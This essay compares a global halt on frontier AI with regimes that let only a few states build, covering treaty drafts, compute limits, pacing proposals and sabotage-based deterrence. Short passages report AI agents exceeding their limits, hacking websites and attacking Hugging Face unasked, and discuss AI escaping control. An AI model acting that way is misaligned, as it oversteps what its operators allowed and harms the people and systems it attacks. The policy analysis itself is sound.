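# A global halt on frontier AI development compared with a regime that lets only a few states build

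## What is being compared, and why does the choice of comparison matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Training such a system takes thousands of specialised chips, so only a few companies can do it, most of them in the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the newest systems are agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own, and they sometimes exceed the limits set for them. Agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

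Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system could take over AI research and design its successors faster than any human team could check the work. People in the field disagree about how near this is. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described today's best models as nowhere near it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, titled a November 2026 essay "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

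In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, which appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers everything that US law already counted as AI, so an American official who speaks of "SI" may mean an ordinary chatbot.

### Two regimes

An exclusive regime is an international arrangement that lets a few states, or projects they control, develop frontier AI and bars all others. A universal halt is an agreement that forbids every state, including the leaders, from advancing frontier AI until stated conditions are met. Many authors call this a moratorium or a pause. Detailed plans exist for both, but neither is in place.

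*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes an exclusive regime in which a single guarded facility, perhaps in Singapore, would have the world's only permission to train advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse any other training run above a set size. They would also withhold AI chips, and the equipment for making them, from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Any state could join and share the proceeds, but only a few selected people would work there; the paper calls for "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". The consortium would stop building whenever it could not show that its systems were safe. This is a mild form of exclusivity, since the builders answer to all the members. In a harsher form, two or three governments would keep their national programmes and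 tell everyone else to stop.

Current policy only faintly resembles a regime that lets only a few states build frontier AI. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on AI supply chains and agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) quotes no clause forbidding any state from building AI, and the State Department had earlier denied that the partnership aimed to isolate any one country. China's foreign ministry still objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

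*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty for a universal halt. The institute is an American group that expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Under the treaty, no country could train AI above a set size, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues insist on including every country because a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

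Both blueprints suggest limiting training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, written as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Researchers call this total a model's training compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would let one institution exceed the limit, while Scher and colleagues would let nobody exceed it. The two limits are not equally strict, because better methods meant that the same number of operations yielded a more capable model in 2025 than in 2023. Still, both would bar a state with no frontier laboratory of its own from exceeding the limit. The regimes differ in how they treat the leading states.

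A halt is "universal" if the prohibition applies to everyone, even if only a few states govern the treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council that runs the agreement at first includes only the United States and China. A universal halt also reaches further than a ban on superintelligence alone, which would let companies keep improving their models up to some point short of it. The best-known call for a superintelligence ban came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and was backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and, according to the full wording in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, strong public buy-in.

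### How the comparison decides the verdict

Saying that a regime makes the world safer, or that it wrongs somebody, means comparing it with some other state of affairs, called the counterfactual. Defenders of an exclusive regime often compare it with an uncontrolled race, in which every company and state that can build frontier AI does so as fast as it can for fear that a rival will get there first.

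Suppose two states lead in AI and a third, smaller state has no frontier laboratory. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Arrangement | Do the two leaders build? | May the small state build? | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled race | Yes | Yes | 20 in 100 |
| Exclusive regime | Yes | No | 10 in 100 |
| Universal halt that holds | No | No | 4 in 100 |
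| Universal halt with one secret violator | No | No | 15 in 100 |

Whether the exclusive regime seems good for a small state depends on the alternative. It leaves the state better off than the race would, because the state gives up a permission to build that it could not have used for years, and the danger to its people falls by half. The same regime looks bad compared with a halt that holds. The state gives up the same permission in both cases, but under the exclusive regime its people's chance of catastrophe is six percentage points higher, all of it from machines that other governments chose to build.

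The last row shows that advocates of either policy can rig the comparison. A halt that one state secretly breaks may be more dangerous than an exclusive regime with good inspectors, so it is unfair for an advocate of the halt to count only a halt that holds. The table also covers only danger. If the two leaders used their systems to find new medicines and shared them, the small state might or might not think a six in a hundred risk worth taking, but it would at least want to be consulted.

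### The Buchanan and Keohane standard

A fair comparison needs a rule about which alternatives count. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) supply one in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, which concerns bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right when its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people subject to those rules have moral reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Legitimacy requires less than justice. States disagree about what justice requires, and if each withheld support from every institution it thought unjust, nobody would get the benefits that only institutions can provide.

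Buchanan and Keohane propose three substantive tests. One of these, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence.

Institutional integrity concerns the gap between what an institution professes and what it does. An institution fails this test if it departs egregiously from its procedures or major goals, or if its practices predictably undermine the goals that justify its existence. One example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, where more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his cronies. An exclusive regime would be open to the same charge if it claimed to protect the world from dangerous AI while its members' laboratories became the main source of the danger.

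Comparative benefit is the test that matters most for a halt. An institution must do what it was set up to do, and do it well enough compared with the alternatives. An alternative casts doubt on an institution's legitimacy if it would bring "significantly greater benefits", is feasible, can be reached "without excessive transition costs", and is itself minimally acceptable in moral terms. A slightly better alternative therefore does not count against the institution, nor does a much better one that nobody could put into practice. Even an alternative that meets all four conditions only calls legitimacy into question, because the test also gives weight to stability and does not require the best possible institution.

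The usual defence of exclusivity is that it is better than an uncontrolled race. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution ought to do more than make everyone better off than they would be with no institution, and the uncontrolled race is the case with no institution. Defenders of an exclusive regime must therefore show that it is better than the race, but by this rule that is not enough if a halt meets the four conditions.

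The three tests are presumptions, not strict requirements. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. It might fail one or two and still be legitimate if there were no feasible and accessible alternative, if life without any institution were bad enough, and if it had the means and the political will to correct its fault. A defender of exclusivity who concedes that the regime is flawed will probably argue this way. This argument works only if a halt is not a feasible and accessible alternative, and it commits the privileged states to correcting the regime's flaws.

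The full standard has two further parts. The first, again a presumption, is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The second is openness, which means that outsiders must be able to find out whether the institution meets the tests, and to contest its goals. An institution that persistently refuses them the information is presumed illegitimate. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the facility that Hausenloy and colleagues describe, where scientists would work in sealed compartments and could go to prison for talking. There may be good reasons to keep secret how to build a dangerous machine, and such reasons can rebut the presumption of openness, but the regime would then have to earn outsiders' trust in some other way.

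### Four questions about a halt

The conditions for a relevant alternative raise four questions about a universal halt. One is whether it would bring significantly greater benefits than letting only a few states build. Protection from catastrophe is the main promised benefit of both regimes, so the answer depends first on whether a halt is safer. Any gain in safety must then be weighed against the forgone benefits of AI.

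A halt appears to meet the moral condition easily, since a limit on training runs violates none of the rights on the short list. Buchanan and Keohane concede, however, that respect for basic rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate an institution and take an unjustifiably large share of its benefits. States barred from building would make this complaint about an exclusive regime. The second question is therefore whether a halt is fairer, which is a stricter standard than minimal acceptability.

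The feasibility of a treaty of this kind depends mostly on enforcement, meaning whether inspectors can detect a violation and whether anyone will act on it. Feasibility is a matter of degree. A halt that would probably hold for ten years but might fail in the eleventh is partly feasible, and the risk of failure reduces its expected benefits.

The fourth question is whether states can reach a halt from their current position. At a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026, Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. But that same month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. An exclusive regime has no advantage here either.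 The allowance for transition costs protects existing institutions, where change would waste what people have built. Like a halt, a treaty that bars most of the world from frontier AI would have to be negotiated from scratch, and with the states it would bar.

### A halt as an option and as a measure

A halt can play two roles in the argument. One is as a practical alternative, something governments could do instead of setting up an exclusive regime. In that role, it must meet all four conditions. If a halt cannot be reached or enforced, the leading states do not act wrongly merely by failing to bring it about, and it no longer counts against the exclusive regime under the comparative benefit test.

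As a moral benchmark, a halt measures what the excluded states lose. Bankruptcy works similarly. A bankrupt firm cannot pay its creditors in full, and no court orders it to, but the court still uses the full debts to calculate each creditor's share of what is left. A creditor who gets less than that share has a grievance. Likewise, even if a halt is not feasible, one can ask how the excluded states would have fared under one, and whether the states that keep building owe them something for the difference. This second use belongs to the stricter question of justice rather than to the comparative benefit test, which covers only feasible alternatives. An exclusive regime could therefore be legitimate and still fail to give the excluded states what they are owed.

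However, a universal halt can serve as a benchmark without being a target, because a partial halt may be worse than none if the cautious states stop and the reckless ones carry on.

The distinction also helps in reading the halt's critics. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). These are separate objections. If a halt is only infeasible, it is not a real option but can still serve as a measure to compare other policies against. If it is undesirable even when everyone complies, it can't serve as a measure either. One of his reasons is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. This counts only against a halt that fails to bind those states, because nobody would build first under a halt that held. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits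 and that careful developers can build it safely, count against even a perfect halt if they are right.

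## What would a global halt forbid, and what would it leave alone?

A treaty to halt frontier AI development has to restrict things that inspectors can count or recognise, because they could not enforce a general ban on advancing it. The most detailed attempt, a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the size of training runs, where owners may keep AI chips, and what research people may do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training instead.

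### Training

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Its training limits are as follows.

| Training run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New model, below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| New model, 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring | 16 H100s would need two years to reach the top of this range |
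| New model, above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Existing model, more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training | Prohibited | A tenth of the limit for a new model |

The prohibition starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below the frontier. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. About 30 models, the first of them GPT-4, had taken more than ten times that amount, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Under a halt on these terms, AI companies could keep selling their best existing models, but they would have to train any new one with less than a tenth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because newer methods might still make new models better than GPT-4.

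The proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below the current maximum. That treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, whereas the AI proposal would not require anyone to delete a model.

Without the limit on further training, a company barred from training a large new model could keep improving a large old one instead. Developers have published many models for anyone to download, and no treaty could now stop people from running them. A treaty could still stop people from making large changes to these models, since such changes take a lot of computing. Smaller adaptations would remain legal, though any that took more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval.

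To get approval, a developer would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations before starting. Inspectors at the site would check that the run used only methods from an approved list, and would have to consent in writing. The treaty's technical body could stop the run partway if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt work it judged safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Some of these exemptions could apply even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold for the main prohibition.

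### Chips

A limit on operations is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Under the table's assumptions, a training run in a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited size in about three hours.

Scher and colleagues would require states, within 120 days, to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would probably affect some universities and small firms, but hardly any hobbyists.

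Companies would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Factories could go on making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips from production to installation. Under the strictest provision, owners would have to switch off any cluster whose use inspectors could not establish. The better the inspectors' methods were, the more ordinary computing could continue.

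### Research and the use of existing models

Training limits and a register of chips would slow AI development without halting it, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms, as Finke points out.

The size of this effect explains the most controversial part of the draft. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the treaty begins would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later. Without telling anyone, a developer could then train a model as capable as those at the edge of the original ban. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed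 about sevenfold by itself.

The draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on methods that would spread a training run across many unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. For banned topics, states would have to prevent teaching and publishing as well as funding. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal and even be encouraged, as long as it did not raise the general abilities of AI.

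Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible. That may be optimistic, because a technique that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans might also let a chatbot learn from fewer books, and an official would have to decide whether to allow it. The draft lets officials adapt the boundary as such cases come up, but researchers could not always know in advance what was legal.

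The halt would let people keep using the AI they already have, which is the permission that matters to most of them. A firm could go on running existing versions of ChatGPT, for example. Scher and colleagues could allow this because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warn that this could change, and that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would have to control inference (running trained models) as well as training.

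There are signs that AI models are becoming more able to help build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that in November 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a law to limit how quickly companies may use a new model to build the next one. Such a law would be pointless if models could not help much with the work. A halt signed today would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models, which would make it more intrusive than the 2025 draft.

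### Other designs

A "hardwired pause" would rely less on watching how people use chips and more on changing the chips. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, who belong to the group that proposed it in 2026, describe it in Mint, an Indian newspaper. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases by building a single model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, into the circuit. As these came into use, states would phase out the older chips. Scientists could still use training-capable chips in internationally governed "preserves", for research they declared and conducted in the open. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

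This design is attractive because it lengthens breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. Under the MIRI draft, the chips that could train a dangerous model would remain in data centres, and a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the extra delay was not clearly worth the loss of so much useful computing. The hardwired pause is meant to achieve most of that delay while keeping the useful computing.

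One drawback of this approach is that states would need a thorough census of existing chips, because a hidden stock would become far more valuable once nobody could buy more of that kind. The professors also warn in Mint that the developers of frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators intervened. A customer who buys a chip with one company's model built in can't switch to a rival's model, and no newcomer would be allowed to train a better one. The MIRI draft would also protect incumbents, since nobody could train a competitor to the existing large models.

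An older and simpler idea is to cap training compute everywhere and do little else to slow research. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global cap in 2023. By the arithmetic above, if algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, a fixed cap becomes mostly ineffective within a few years. This is why the later MIRI draft adds restrictions on research.

Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, has also argued for prohibiting only superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently. A narrow ban would give up far fewer of AI's benefits than a general halt, and it is easier to explain to voters than a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

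It is hard to know when a company is about to break a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no one can safely test for that. Because nobody can predict how capable a model will be before training it, a company might break the ban by accident. A workable ban would therefore need to stop companies at some earlier warning point. The lower that point is, the more the ban resembles a general halt. The MIRI draft sets it very low by treating any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

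A middle course could prohibit specific dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers without help. Finke notes that such a ban would not need loosening later if it captured the danger accurately. But nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around.

### How a halt would end

How much the world would lose from a universal halt depends on the conditions for ending it. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early. He expects a halt on AI to end in steps, with states raising the limit on training each time they meet a condition.

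The simplest condition for ending a halt is a fixed date. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may not be any safer by then. Companies that expect the halt to end on schedule could also spend its last years preparing to build as fast as possible afterward.

Many treaties also let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its interests. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That would give the signatories time to leave and stay ahead if a state outside the treaty began to build one. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to cooperate with measures to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The longer period mainly protects everyone else from the state that leaves.

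Governments could instead ask experts to decide when to end the halt. A council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the halt, and recommend ending it if it no longer made much difference. Finke argues that a government may care more about unemployment than the council does, or may accept more risk, and so will hesitate to sign a treaty that lets experts overrule it. Governments might object less if the council answered a narrower question, such as whether researchers had solved a published list of safety problems.

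One type of condition for raising the limit is what Finke calls progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. He rates it the most accurate type because it is tied to the dangers that justified the halt, but it is easy to get wrong. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had counted the first result as proof of safety, states would have raised the limit too early.

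Scher and colleagues set no end date for the halt, which they expect might have to last decades. They suggest ending it once safety researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. As a further condition, they suggest creating a single AI development project under global monitoring.

Finke assumes that everyone outside the global project would still face the original limits, so the halt would give way to something close to the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. A universal halt could therefore lead to exclusive rights, but states would set them up together, after the safety research, instead of leaving them with whoever was ahead at the start. Finke doubts that states would create the project, because it could become more powerful than any of them.

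Finke's own recommendation combines several of these conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, but Finke would drop this clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

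The two plans differ most in what happens when states disagree. Under Finke's plan, an extension needs agreement, so a state that wanted to resume building could apparently let the halt lapse by rejecting every proposal. Under the MIRI draft, any member of the council that runs the treaty can veto a lasting change to the training limits, so one member could keep the halt in force for every state that stayed in the treaty. Governments that fear a premature restart will prefer the MIRI rule, while those that fear giving up AI indefinitely will prefer Finke's and may refuse to sign anything else.

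### Halting and pacing

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals to control the pace of AI development. Neither proposed a halt.

Amodei wants a law for frontier AI companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that passed a set level of ability without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power, but he gives no values for them. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

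OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a broadly similar proposal. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, co-wrote it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's paper calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first, a company would have to show that it could reliably monitor what its model was doing.

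In theory, pacing could become a halt. If a regulator set the first threshold at the level of today's best models, and no company could prove that its safeguards were good enough, they would all have to stop. But a halt forbids frontier development from the start, while pacing allows it until a company reaches a threshold that it can't justify crossing. Until someone specifies the thresholds, no one can tell whether they would stop any development.

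Both companies expect to keep developing AI. OpenAI writes that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. The day after the post appeared, Altman predicted that AI progress would speed up again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Amodei (2026) had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "Progress will still seem fast". His waiting period would last months, whereas Finke's halt would last five years and MIRI's possibly decades.

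Pacing also differs from a universal halt in whom it binds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party, and suspects he would not. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but Diario TI reported that he would combine his proposed American law with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. American companies would keep building under supervision while their government tried to stop Chinese companies from catching up. This makes his plan closer to an exclusive regime than to a universal halt in whom it binds.

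## What is the case for letting a few states keep building?

People who defend exclusive rights to build frontier AI disagree about who should hold them. Amodei wants the democracies, which in practice means American companies, to stay ahead of China by denying it the best chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival great powers to restrain each other with threats of sabotage and to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and pariah states. Hausenloy and colleagues would close every national project and allow only a single international one.

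Only the single project needs a treaty that bars everyone else from building frontier AI. Under Amodei's plan, China could keep trying to build it but would run short of chips. Under the great-power standoff, most smaller states could also try, but they couldn't threaten the great powers' projects or protect their own.

Defenders of these plans rely, to varying degrees, on four claims: that fewer builders will race less, that a builder with a lead can use some of it to work on safety, that the world will keep receiving the benefits of AI, and that no hostile state will build the most powerful systems first.

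### A lead for the democracies

Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, expects great benefits from AI, largely in medicine, and believes developers can build it safely. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, a ten-year halt would let many people die of illnesses that AI could have cured.

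Amodei is confident about safety because he thinks developers can change the odds of disaster. In his view, the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". In reply, thezvi says that Amodei asserts all this more than he argues for it. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for future systems.

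*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei on the danger of a hostile state, China, leading in AI. He fears that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are careful to prevent. He also fears that even if those projects kept control of their AI, China could use it to dominate the democracies militarily, for example with drones.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

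1. If the democracies stop, China will carry on and build the most powerful AI first.
2. That would be worse than American companies building it first, because Chinese developers would take less care and their government could use the result to dominate other countries.
3. American companies are ahead, so they can give up some speed for safety and still arrive first.
4. Delay costs lives that AI could have saved.

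The democracies should therefore keep building, lengthen their lead and spend some of it on safety.

The first premise fails if an agreement could bind China. The argument also holds only if American developers are the careful ones. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei concedes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

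Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks "a Chinese lead" is too vague to support Amodei's argument. The country with the best model may not have the most factories, engineers or minerals, and a drone fleet needs all of these. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that powerful AI may obey nobody when he writes about safety, but assuming that it will obey Beijing when he writes about China. That objection is only partly fair, since Amodei lists loss of control and military domination as separate dangers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further. It questions whether China is racing in the way American companies describe, and points out that some of the people who promote this story want government contracts and lighter regulation.

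Amodei argues that democracies should maintain a lead "as large as possible", in a September essay quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To keep that lead, he relies heavily on export controls, the rules on what companies may sell abroad. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposals. He wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips remotely in foreign data centres. He also wants AI companies to guard their models' weights against theft, and he wants to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

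American policy falls short of this. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV reported that he was open to selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and had held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia. China can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Yet the controls seem to work where they apply. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an analysis that put the total computing power of chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, at four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two per cent in 2027.

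### What a lead of six to twelve months can buy

Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. His colleague Chhabra said six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The usual estimate is seven months, but it counts only public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

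Suppose American companies could build a dangerously capable system in 24 months at full speed, and Chinese companies could do it in 33. If the Americans refuse to be overtaken, they can delay by at most nine months, whether they stop work for that long or work throughout at a little under three-quarters of full speed.

That is less than Amodei wants. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on safety before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His estimated lead of six to twelve months would cover one year only at the top of the range. A country that used its whole lead for safety work would be level with China just as the systems became dangerous, when he thinks a lead matters most.

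He proposes to solve this by lengthening the lead with export measures, which Kumari reported he expects to take effect over three to five years. But in September he worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. If both forecasts are right, much of the extra time will come after that danger has already arrived.

Stopping distillation might work faster. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be around 18 months without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models, steal them or copy methods that others had already shown to work. Anthropic has hidden more of its models' reasoning and says early evidence suggests that this cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards.

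The calculation above may be too pessimistic for another reason. If Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones, an American slowdown would leave them less to follow and slow them down too. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could slow development considerably without losing its lead, though the lead would shrink. This supports Amodei's case for pacing but weakens his case against stopping, because the more Chinese progress depends on American progress, the less likely China would be to race ahead if American companies stopped.

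Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, proposes making room for safety work by using America's surplus of chips instead of giving up months of its lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he reckons the American laboratory is perhaps 1.9 times as fast. It could match its rival's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. The chip advantage lasts as long as the export controls do, so the laboratory could keep doing this after it would have used up a lead in months.

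The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's priorities for how companies would use the time: more reliable operations, alignment (getting AI to act on the values its makers intend), research into what goes on inside models, and more testing. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which gives some idea of the scale of this work. Profile reported that the company had moved dozens of specialists to safety projects and was moving over 100 more, had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and had built isolated computing environments. Smaller-scale work on models continued, which would recover part of the lost time. If every American company delayed for six weeks, they would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

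A state can also lose its lead to theft before using it. Parrack warns that a state that stole an American model's weights could make up most of the gap overnight, and he writes that the companies are not on track to keep out a determined government. This strengthens the case for using some of the lead to improve security first. It also means the months in these estimates depend on the companies' defences holding.

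The American companies also compete with one another. Only a few months usually separate them, so each has much less time to spare than the country does. They could agree to slow down together, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law may treat such an agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output. A new law could permit these agreements, and Amodei has asked for one. Until it passes, barring China leaves the race among American companies unchanged. Amodei admits that a leading company pulls others toward its safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

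Even a government that could make the companies use the lead for safety might not want to. A leader has room to slow down, but it could instead press on and widen the gap. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, who complains that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill and that the bill contained none of the strong measures in Amodei's essay. Anthropic may still support a stricter one. But the case for a lead depends on what the leaders will do with it, and so far they have committed to little.

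### Great powers that hold each other back

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argues with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that fear will restrain the great powers, as it did in the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Their argument does not depend on trusting the builders.

They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dictate terms to every other state, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them all. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project whether or not it would succeed. Spies could learn what a laboratory was doing, and insiders or hackers could spoil its training runs. Training goes wrong unpredictably even without interference, so the victim might never be sure that anyone had attacked. If covert methods failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or bomb the centre as a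 last resort. Building underground would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and not stop hackers. They conclude that no state that knew all this would make a serious bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they propose that governments tell each other which acts would provoke which response, agree not to fortify large data centres, and place them far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, so that no one destroyed a data centre that was only running a chatbot.

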